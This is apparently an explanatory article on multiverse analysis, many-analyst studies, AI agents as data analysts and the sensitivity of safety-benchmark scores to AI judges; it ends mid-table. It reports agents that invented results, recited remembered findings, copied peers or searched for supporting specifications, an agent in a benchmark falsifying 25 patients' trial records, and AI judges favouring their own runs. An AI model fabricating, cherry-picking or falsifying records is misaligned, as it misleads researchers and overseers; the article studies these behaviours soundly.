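- For the hurricanes, the effect was weak and rarely significant under every graph, so bad control variables do not explain its fragility.
- For a job-training programme, the full set of estimates ran from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700. The negative estimates came from specifications that ignored what people had earned before the programme. Regressions that controlled for earlier earnings gave gains of about $1,000, which were compatible with the results of an experiment.
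- For the effect of union membership on wages, one in five estimates in the combined set was negative. But under each of six graphs, the overall estimate was positive and significant.

In the union case, the analyst should control for occupation if people choose it before joining a union, but not if joining leads to a different occupation, because controlling for it would then remove part of the effect. Okubo also considered a seventh graph, in which occupation both affects union membership and is affected by it. If that graph is right, no choice of control variables in these data can estimate the effect. The positive result therefore holds only if one of the other six graphs is right.

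### Does the median mean anything?

How often a result appears in a specification curve depends on how many options the analyst listed for each decision, which has nothing to do with how likely those options are to be right. Yet readers naturally treat the middle of the curve as the best estimate, and a result that appears in most specifications as probably true. Rohrer and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the "illusion of probability".

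In the example with eight specifications, the median is 1.8 marks. Suppose the analyst adds a second, almost identical way to score the tutored topics, which gives the same four estimates. This increases the number of specifications to 12 and the median to 2.3 without any new evidence. The rule against redundant specifications is partly meant to prevent this, but analysts also have to use judgement to decide when two options are different enough.

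Duplicate specifications distort the joint test less than they distort the median. The analyst runs the same 12 specifications on the shuffled data, so the duplicates affect both the real and the shuffled results, and the false-positive rate stays at its intended level. A lopsided set of specifications can therefore still give a valid test of whether there is any effect, but not a trustworthy estimate of its size.

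Sociologists often use a different summary, the robustness ratio:

R = average estimate / √(average squared standard error + variance of the estimates)

By convention, a finding is robust if R is at least 2. The eight tutoring estimates average 1.8, with a standard error of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so R is about 1.5. The finding is not robust by this standard, although every estimate is positive. For union wages, R was 1.05, largely because the combined set of estimates mixed answers to different causal questions.

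One remedy is to weight specifications by how well they fit the data. The sociologist Adam Slez proposed this in 2019, arguing that treating all models as equally credible exaggerates the uncertainty. Cristobal Young, who had helped develop the robustness ratio, replied that such weighting amounts to choosing a model. In Slez's own example, one model received 94% of the weight. Weighting by fit could also favour specifications that give the wrong answer about causes, because a collider such as fatigue can predict depression very well.

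Okubo instead splits the variance of the estimates into two parts. If graph g has weight w_g, and its estimates have an average of m_g and a variance of V_g, then

total variance = Σ w_g V_g + Σ w_g (m_g − m)²

where m is the weighted average across all the graphs. The first part is disagreement among specifications that share a causal account, and the second is disagreement between the accounts. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, the two accounts of fatigue gave averages of roughly 0.15 and −0.02. With equal weights, at least 95% of the variance lies between the accounts. The overall average is about 0.065, which is wrong under either of them.

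A median is therefore most useful when the specifications share an estimand and their estimates lie close together, in which case it hardly matters which specification the reader picks. When the estimates form separate clusters, the analyst should report each cluster and the choice that divides them. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers in several disciplines, likewise recommend a separate multiverse for each estimand. This requires defining the estimand carefully. *Visualizing vastness*, an article on graphs for multiverse analysis, also starts from a target estimand, but its example, "the effect of gender on wages", could mean the whole gap or only the gap between men and women in the same job.

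### What a multiverse and a panel of teams each miss

A multiverse analysis can isolate the effect of a single choice, because the analyst changes that choice while holding the others fixed. Teams in a many-analysts study differ in dozens of ways at once, which is a large part of why Breznau and colleagues could explain so little of the variation among their teams' results.

A multiverse includes only the choices its authors noticed, and some are hard to spot even in the code, as the study of school-leaving laws showed. It also usually relies on one team's code, so it doesn't show, as the Many-Economists Project did, how differently people carry out the same written instructions. That may be why Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 estimates from the red-card data varied less than those of the ten teams that clearly studied the same question.

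Some of what a multiverse leaves out is error, such as the reversed brain maps in NARPS. Leaving out these errors makes it easier to judge what the data can support, but harder to judge how far to trust a typical published paper.

The two methods also weight choices differently. In a panel, an option that most analysts prefer has more influence on the median, while a multiverse usually gives rare and popular options equal weight. An option's popularity is some evidence of its quality, but sometimes weak evidence. For example, most teams in the finance project used percentage changes, even though these cause problems with daily data.

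Analysts on a panel can also object that the data cannot test the hypothesis, as some did in the immigration study. But a multiverse produces an estimate from every specification, whether or not the data suit the question. Because each design uses a single dataset, neither can reveal a flaw in the data.

Combining the two would let many people propose the forks and one team run the analyses. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) explains how to do this, with an example from a project on semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. The aim is to make it harder for one team to add or omit options selectively. AI agents can list forks too, as in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). A longer list is not necessarily better, because each contributor may suggest an option that only they would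 defend, and the 1,216 specifications in the inflammation example show how easily such options can hide a real effect. Someone still has to decide which suggestions to reject, preferably before seeing the estimates they give.

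## AI agents as the analysts

The 164 human teams in the finance project put in roughly 27 person-years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a 2026 paper by Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao. That year, several research groups replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. An agent can finish an analysis in an hour or less for a few dollars. Researchers can also assign an agent its beliefs and instructions, which they could not do with people.

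### Five personas and three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each AI agent a hypothesis to test on one of three datasets. The first was the red-card dataset. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The third came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family. Each agent worked alone and had at most an hour to clean the data, choose a statistical model and state whether the data supported the hypothesis.

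Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance. In the red-card analysis, it was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. Otherwise, one agent might have reported an odds ratio and another a difference in probabilities, and the numbers would have differed even if the agents agreed. Fixing the estimand partly answers Auspurg and Brüderl's objection that the human teams had studied different questions. But the agents still chose which variables to adjust for, and that choice can change what an estimate means.

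Each agent's instructions also gave it one of five personas. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one was already convinced it was true. A fourth, "confirmation-seeking" persona was to search exhaustively for defensible specifications that supported the hypothesis. The fifth was a stronger version whose main goal was to maximise the supporting evidence.

A separate AI auditor read each run's transcript and checked the reported numbers against the code's output. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 21–23% of runs with the first three personas, but 53% and 57% with the two confirmation-seeking ones.

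The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit reduced the personas' influence but did not eliminate it. However, these two personas differ in both belief and instructions. The sceptical and convinced personas, which differ mainly in belief, gave fairly similar results. Both gaps therefore seem to come mostly from telling the agent to search for a supporting result.

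### When a belief is enough

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that giving an AI agent a belief could be enough to change its results. The agents analysed four questions, including the one about immigration and social policy. Each persona contained a short paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams.

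The task may explain the conflict with Bertran and colleagues' result. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit ten specifications in each of ten rounds, while able to see the earlier results, and then choose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as they searched, and grew again when they chose what to report. When two agents saw a similar small negative association, one treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

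The comparison with humans is less informative than the 72% suggests. Miao and colleagues classified the human teams by their belief in the hypothesis, although they call the gap between the teams ideological. That belief was almost unrelated to the teams' views on immigration and not significantly associated with their results, so the agents may have reproduced a difference that was partly noise. The agents also differed far more than the humans in the strength of the evidence they reported, with a z-value gap of 5.7 compared with 0.6.

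### 150 agents and one dominant choice

Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance project with 150 Claude agents, but changed the data and some of the questions. The agents estimated six yearly trends from about 7 billion records of trades and quotes for an American fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because, in trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' work. The experiment's three stages cost $1,558 in total.

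For each trend, Gao and Xiao looked for the single choice that explained most of the variance in the first-stage estimates. The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and price impact is how far a trade moves the price.

| Trend | Median (% a year) | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | dollars or number of shares | 95% |
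| Quoted spread | −6.2 | 0.4 | logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact | −10.3 | 10.3 | type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread | 4.8 | 5.3 | how to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if share prices rise. Within each group, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. The 95% figure therefore mostly reflects agents estimating two different quantities that are both called volume, and a clearer question would have removed nearly all of the disagreement. For three of the six trends, though, no single choice explained more than about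 a fifth of the variance.

The choices also depended on the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet measured how successive price changes were correlated, while all of those running the larger Claude Opus compared price movements over short and long intervals. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7. An organiser who used only Codex would have seen near-agreement about trading volume because nearly all the agents chose the same measure.

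### Fewer paths than people take

All 150 Claude agents estimated trends by fitting a regression line, whereas most of the human finance teams had averaged percentage changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to use regression.

*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original finance project's instructions. The trading data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. Its 158 sets of estimates were generally less spread out than those of the 164 human teams. The model nearly always avoided daily data and rarely removed the opening and closing minutes of trading. It also rarely removed outliers, perhaps partly because it never saw the data. For the more complicated measures,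 its typical estimate also differed from the humans', and restricting the comparison to the best human work barely changed this.

Huang and colleagues call such departures from human results "AI errors", but they don't claim the humans were right. Some of the human teams' absurd trends came from averaging percentage changes in daily data. In *AI "Errors"*, a short account of the study, Menkveld (2026) points out that the humans' negative estimates could go beyond −100,000% a year, while the agents' did not, and he calls this difference a benevolent error. A narrow set of habits can keep agents away from bad methods as well as good ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

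### Review without agreement, imitation with it

In the second stage of Gao and Xiao's experiment, two AI reviewers commented on each agent's report, and the agent could then revise it. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range of their estimates changed by less than 11% for every trend. For market efficiency, 39% of agents moved towards the median and 43% moved away from it. Peer review had also made little difference among the human researchers in the Many-Economists Project.

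The agents then saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the interquartile range of their estimates fell by 80–99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the method in the top-rated reports.

The agents' behaviour on trading volume makes it hard to attribute their changes to better judgement. Of the agents that had measured dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the groups were still about the size they had been in the first stage (90 measuring dollars and 60 counting shares), roughly 97 agents would have ended up counting shares and 53 measuring dollars. Most agents would have switched measures, but the group would still have been divided. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were agreeing on whom to copy. The human finance teams also converged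 after seeing highly rated papers, but the organisers could not tell whether the teams were learning or conforming.

### A robustness check for $56

Since many of the agents had rediscovered the same few choices, Gao and Xiao built a second system that lists the choices once and then tests them systematically. It starts from a published paper's data and code, and a different agent carries out each step:

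1. One agent reproduces the published estimate. The process stops if it fails.
2. Another lists every plausible option for each choice, including options it suspects are wrong.
3. A validator rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using criteria based on Simonsohn and colleagues' rules for a specification curve. It also selects the method for calculating p-values before any new estimate exists.
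4. Another agent writes and runs the code for 100 to 250 specifications.
5. A reviewer checks the code and can send it back.
6. Two further agents compare the results with what the authors wrote and produce a report.

Gao and Xiao tried this on ten papers from the archive of a leading management journal. The median cost was $56 a paper, with about three hours of computing. The code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test.

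A published result "survives" in a specification if the estimate has the same sign as the original and p is below 0.05. Gao and Xiao also had an OpenAI model repeat the whole process on all ten papers without access to the first results.

| Paper | Published sign, Claude | Survives, Claude | Survives, OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
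| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F (secondary analysis) | 68% | 20% | 0% |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

In the Claude run, the main result usually kept its direction but often lost its significance. Only two main results survived in more than half of the specifications. One of them was from Paper F, whose main analysis the OpenAI model did not test.

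The survival rates differed widely between the two runs. The three results in the table with the highest rates in the Claude run (A, D and J) all had rates of zero in the OpenAI run. The three with the highest rates in the OpenAI run (B, H and I) had rates of 10% or less in the Claude run. Gao and Xiao report that the overall verdicts agreed for six of the ten papers, and they trace three of the four disagreements to the method for calculating p-values. A third model, which repeated the validator's job on four papers, rejected all the available methods for A and D. One agent's ruling at step 3 can therefore decide whether a paper looks robust.

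A high survival rate can also be misleading. Paper J's result survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened, which suggests that something other than the treatment caused the result.

The specific problems are more useful than the percentages. Five papers contained a statement about a particular choice that their own data contradicted. One paper reported a similar result without a certain group of treated units, but the estimate fell to almost zero when the agents removed them. A person could check such a claim in minutes if they knew which paper it came from, but Gao and Xiao withheld the papers' identities to protect the authors. Five of the ten papers were not randomly selected, so the results are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

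### How unusual is a reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a different summary, the m-value. It places a reported result t among the results of many other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below t, share at or above t)

The reference set for the immigration question contains 4,392 specifications taken from the AI agents' logs, and it cost about $100 to build. The m-value compares a team's result with the results of other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with results the same analysis could give on other data. If 44 of the specifications had a z-value at or below a team's, the share would be 1% and the team's m-value would be twice that, or 0.02.

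If the human results were typical of the reference set, 5% of them would have m below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

A simpler explanation is that agents try a narrower range of analyses than people do, so human results fall at the edges of the agents' distribution even when nobody has selected them. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. The human teams also had little reason to be selective, since they became co-authors whatever they found. Rebuilding the reference set with a Codex model gave very similar m-values, but that could also happen if both models are narrower than people. For now, a small m-value is better evidence that an analysis is unusual for an agent than that a researcher cherry-picked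 it.

### Choices that are not on the list

Most of these methods depend on a list of choices. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. Huang and colleagues coded the agents' work against the list from the human finance project, so they would have missed any choice that only the agents made.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a list of analytic decisions from existing analyses. They took 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card runs and the code of 19 of the original human teams, had a model extract each decision, and grouped the decisions that did the same thing. The model assigned two options to the same fork unless one competent analyst could use both in the same script.

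The result was 317 forks with 777 options. Bertran and colleagues had used a list with 21 slots, and a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted from these runs fit none of the slots. The earlier codebook lacked 60% of the decision points that Balaji and colleagues found most often.

Those figures overstate how much the shorter list missed. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, though the common ones were stable. Some of the newly found choices, such as hiding software warnings, cannot change an estimate. Balaji and colleagues also tested how well the forks predicted whether an analysis would support the hypothesis. In analyses held back for testing, the 17 forks that were both common and disputed explained 26% of the variation in this outcome, and a broader set of 36 explained 29%. The method of computing standard errors contributed most. The two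 sets explained only 3% and 8% of the variation in odds ratios.

Omitting a single choice can still change the result substantially. In Gao and Xiao's assessment of Paper I, the Claude validator required every specification to allow for different trends between groups before the treatment. The OpenAI model never listed that option, and the survival rate was 46% instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, which should catch more omissions but cannot add an option that all the models overlook.

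### Remembered answers and AI auditors

In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others repeated the published red-card findings from memory. The auditor read complete transcripts partly to catch this. It would have more trouble spotting an agent that ran real code but steered towards an answer it remembered. Agents were less likely to remember the programming trial's results because the trial was recent, and Bertran and colleagues also reversed its hypothesis.

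Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the first halves of several paragraphs from the original finance paper, and it could not reproduce the rest. They acknowledge that a model can learn a paper's contents without being able to recite it, but argue that any such learning would have made the agents more like the human teams. It could also have made them less like the human teams, because the finance paper explains why averaging percentage changes in daily data goes wrong.

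AI auditors raise a similar problem. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analysts. The auditor rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26–48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured familiar methods. The auditor was not always lenient towards Sonnet, since it rejected 48% of the runs in which Sonnet was given the strongest confirmation-seeking persona.

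Miao and colleagues used a model from a different company to review their agents' final analyses, and it passed 137 of 160 (86%). They also asked three people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review 40 of the analyses, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The model agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), which is about what those pass rates would produce by chance. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another either.

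All of these reviewers worked from short summaries. Balaji and colleagues found that the agents' written reports mentioned only about 64% of the decisions in their code, and the human teams' reports mentioned 53%. The high pass rates are therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound, but they show that analyses with opposite conclusions can look acceptable on paper, which is worrying.

### The same tools for cherry-picking and checking

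One of Miao and colleagues' agent runs cost $1.68 and took about 15 minutes. Gao and Xiao typically spent $56 on checking a paper. For the same amount, a researcher could buy 33 such runs, each with 100 specifications, and publish the result that suited them best.

Bertran and colleagues want researchers who use AI analysts to disclose their prompts and report a full range of specifications. This would help readers of honest work, but a researcher who wanted to mislead could disclose one innocent prompt and leave out the other runs. Complete logs would be harder to fake, but only if someone could check that nothing was missing.

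An outsider with access to the data can run a check without relying on the author's candour. Journals could use such checks to find the two or three choices that affect a result most, then ask the authors to defend them. Gao and Xiao favour this over automatic verdicts, and the disagreement between their models supports their view. Unpublished manuscripts and confidential data make these checks harder, though Huang and colleagues partly solve this by running the model's code locally.

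Agents can also test whether a written method is complete. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the specification documented by one human red-card team, and let them fill in the gaps and depart from it for good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices missing from the specification made little difference. If the estimates had varied widely, the agents' code would have shown which details the team needed to add.

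## Safety benchmarks scored by different AI judges

In safety testing, developers and outside auditors also use an AI judge to decide whether each of the tested model's answers is harmful. Two evaluators who choose different judges can therefore get different safety scores from the same answers.

### From a harmful request to a score

A safety benchmark is a set of requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, such as a request for help with fraud. The evaluator collects the model's answers, has the judge grade them, converts the grades into verdicts and combines the verdicts into a score. Each step has at least one fork:

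| Step | What the evaluator chooses | Some options |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | which harms to cover and how to word them | plain English; a disguised version; another language |
| Responses | how many answers to collect per request | one; ten |
| AI judge | the judge model and the judge prompt (its written instructions) | grade the whole answer; grade it claim by claim |
| Verdict rule | where "harmful" begins | any real answer; specific harmful details; 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 5 |
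| Summary | how to combine the verdicts | average rate; worst category; any failure in ten attempts |

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) concerns the first row. It argues that testing one standard wording of each request understates how much a model's safety depends on phrasing. The lower rows matter even when the model's answers stay the same.

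*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of requests and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its prompt and a verdict rule. Answers from 13 models to all five sets of requests were graded with all five scorers. On the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

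Much of this gap arises because the scorers have different estimands. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the scorer that gave 12% requires specific harmful details. If a model answers a question about fraud only in general terms, the first scorer marks the answer unsafe and the second marks it safe. Auspurg and Brüderl similarly argued that the red-card teams were estimating different quantities.

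Changing the AI judge shifted the unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across judges and 9.9 across requests. This pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. Models at either end of the safety ranking mostly stayed there, but one in the middle moved nine places.

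### Twelve prompts for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 prompts on a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept the definition of harm fixed. An answer was harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in question. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and the judge scored every answer under each prompt.

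The prompts differed in two planned ways. Half contained instructions to break an answer into claims and assess each one, and the rest contained instructions to give a single overall judgement. Within each group, half the prompts also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, intending the three to mean the same thing.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across the 12 prompts was about 8.8 points, four times the 2.2-point standard error from using only 400 requests. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

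The wording of the prompts affected the rate more than either planned difference did. Averaged over all six models, the rate was 10.7% for claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% for overall judgements, but 8.4% for the second wordings and 17.0% for the third. DeepSeek's rate was 21.1% with a claim-by-claim prompt that began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

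It is not clear why the third wordings were stricter in all four combinations. Zhang points to phrases in the personas, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", but the prompts without a persona show the same pattern. The paper's appendix includes only the opening instructions, so the cause could be in the rest of the prompt.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests. The average rate across the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a spread of about 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their rate varied by 39.6 points, which is enough to account for about 10 of those 12. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. Zhang suggests that the wording had so much influence on copyright because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. An evaluator concerned with cybercrime or chemical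 weapons could report copyright separately and get a much steadier rate for everything else.

Under every prompt, DeepSeek had the highest rate and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. GPT-4.1's rate was sometimes only slightly higher than MiniMax M2's.

### A small multiverse for two models

The order of the models in between was less stable. The table compares GLM-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under each of the 12 prompts. Each cell is GLM-5's harmful-response rate minus Sonnet's, so a positive number means GLM-5 did worse.

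| Judge prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, persona | 7.9 − 5.8 = 2.1 | 8.3 − 4.8 = 3.5 | 21.1 − 18.7 = 2.4 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 13.8 − 10.1 = 3.7 | 11.9 − 8.3 = 3.6 | 26.6 − 19.4 = 7.2 |
| Overall, persona | 15.0 − 16.8 = −1.8 | 12.9 − 13.1 = −0.2 | 22.1 − 21.9 = 0.2 |
| Overall, no persona | 18.1 − 18.1 = 0.0 | 11.8 − 10.9 = 0.9 | 23.0 − 21.8 = 1.2 |

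GLM-5 did worse under nine prompts, better under two and equally well under one, with a median difference of about 1.7 points. The wording changes both models' rates a lot, but mostly raises or lowers them together. The prompt's structure affects the comparison more. GLM-5 was 2.1 to 7.2 points behind under claim-by-claim prompts, while the two models were within 2 points of each other under prompts for an overall judgement. An evaluator with good reason to prefer one structure could drop the six prompts that use the other and get a clearer answer.

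Most of these differences are small for a benchmark of 400 requests, where one percentage point is four answers. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the two models' order differed between at least two of the prompts in 83.6% of the resamples. With fewer prompts, that percentage would be lower and the ranking would look less fragile, because each added prompt is another chance for a close pair to change places.

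Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. If it graded them too leniently, GLM-5 would look worse under all 12 prompts, and rewording the prompt would not reveal the bias. Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which prompt is right.

### Steady totals, unsteady verdicts

An AI judge can also give different verdicts when nothing about it has changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this with Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge decides which of two answers is better. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts with o3-mini's. It ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its output.

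Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini similar total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs.

The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's, a net change of seven. If such changes are like coin tosses, the typical gap between the two sides would be about √105, or ten. Four times as many prompts would produce about four times as many changes but only double the typical gap, so the average would be steadier, though individual verdicts would be no more reliable.

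This kind of noise cannot explain DeepSeek's 24-point range in Zhang's experiment. A wording that makes the judge stricter pushes verdicts in one direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling out.

Yorke also changed the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the default prompt, but rerunning the two prompts unchanged also changed 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves about 6.7 percentage points due to the new instructions, though the total moved by only half a point.

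Asking for a verdict without any reasoning had a larger effect. The total fell by 4.1 points and 41.6% of outcomes changed, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. These verdicts were also more repeatable, with only 5.6% changing on a rerun. That doesn't show they were more accurate, since a judge that called every pair a tie would give the same verdicts on every rerun.

Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so 21.2% is probably higher than usual. On a rerun, 43% of outcomes changed when the default judge had called an exact tie, compared with about 5% when it had a clear preference.

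Errors that cancel out do little harm to an overall comparison of two models. They matter more when someone acts on a single verdict, for example by sending an answer to a safety reviewer, using the preferred answer to train another model, or holding back a release because of one failure. They can also matter on a crowded leaderboard. The three identical runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

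### When the judge model changes

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) compares five judge models. Each graded the same 330 answers with the same prompt, and their average harm scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten more recent judge models. On a task with yes-or-no verdicts, changing the model altered 4.1% of the verdicts on average, and changing the amount of detail in the prompt altered 2.5%. The judges were 96.5% accurate, but the labels used to measure accuracy came partly from their own majority vote. They were also given the correct answer, which doesn't exist for judgments of harmfulness.

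Equally accurate judges can still produce different scores if they make different kinds of errors. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% with the most detailed prompt. If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong with both prompts, this difference changes the measured score by about 2 points.

The effect of a judge model is easy to misread if the prompt changes too. In Zhang's second experiment, which used three judge models, GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet, even though its average harmful-response rate was higher (14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax). GLM-5 had received only the third wordings, and Sonnet's average with those wordings in the main experiment was 17.0%.

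Some conclusions change little under a different judge. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, a second judge model regraded all 15,822 answers. The overall share judged unsafe fell from 53.6% to 50.0%, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used three AI judges to evaluate a training method meant to make models safer in less widely used languages. For one model, the failure rate before training was 22%, 17% or 20%, depending on the judge. After training with either of two variants of the method, it was below 8% under every judge. The judges disagreed on which variant was better, but the difference between the variants was small.

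Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges were more consistent about overt harms such as violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also warn against relying on simple agreement rates. One judge gave the same safety verdict on translated versions of an answer 98.7% of the time, but its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so its verdicts would usually have matched regardless of what the answers said.

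### Combining several judges

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from four AI judges. The benchmark puts an agent under pressure to meet a target that it cannot reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and it falsified the records of the other 25. Each judge scores a run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation, and the median score determines the verdict.

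At least three of the four judges gave scores on the same side of the cut-off in 96.5% of runs. The judges were also among the 12 models under test, so Li and colleagues excluded each judge's scores for its own runs. Including them would have changed 6 of 318 verdicts but not the ranking.

In one of those six runs, the verdict depended on the rule for combining scores. GPT-5.5 was both the agent and one of the judges. GPT-5.5 and Grok gave the run 0, while Claude and Gemini gave it 3. The median of all four scores is 1.5, which counts as safe, but without GPT-5.5's score the median is 3, a violation. A rule that flagged a run whenever any judge scored it as a violation would have flagged this one with or without GPT-5.5's score.

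All six verdicts changed from safe to violation when the agent's own score was removed, and Li and colleagues read this as confirmation that judges favour themselves. However, the scoring method almost guaranteed that any change would go in this direction. The judges had split two against two in every case, which the median usually counts as safe, so usually only removing a "safe" vote could change the verdict. The judges' separate ratings are better evidence of favouritism, because three of the four judges found violations in their own runs less often than the other judges did, by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

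Combining judges can bring scores closer to human ratings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three judge models, the average deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity fell by 35–37%. But as with the finance teams, averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

### How the summary can reverse a ranking

Even when the verdicts are settled, a model's ranking can depend on how the evaluator summarises them. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest rate of violations, at 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity, at 1.68. The violation rate counts only scores of 3 or more, so it leaves out the 2s that the judges give for negligence. As with the NARPS brain maps, applying a cut-off removes information about how close each result came to it.

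The same reversal can happen with a simple count of failures. Suppose a benchmark covers fraud, harassment, cybercrime and weapons, with 100 requests in each category. Model A fails six requests in each category, the same six every time. Model B never fails in the first three categories, but it has an independent 8% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a weapons request.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
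|---|---|---|---|
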